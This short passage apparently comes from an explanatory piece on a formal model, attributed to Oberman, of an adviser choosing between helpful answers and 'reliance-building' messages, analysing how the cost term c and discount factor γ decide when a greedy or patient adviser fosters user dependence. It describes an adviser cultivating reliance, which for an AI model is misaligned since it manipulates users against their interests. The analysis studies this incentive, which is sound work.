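The protection from greedy use also depends on c being positive. Oberman assumes it is, meaning that people like the reliance-building message slightly less than the helpful answer. If they liked it more, c would be negative, and an adviser with γ = 0 would send it in every round. Reliance would then grow as it does with a patient adviser, although the patient adviser eventually stops sending the message.
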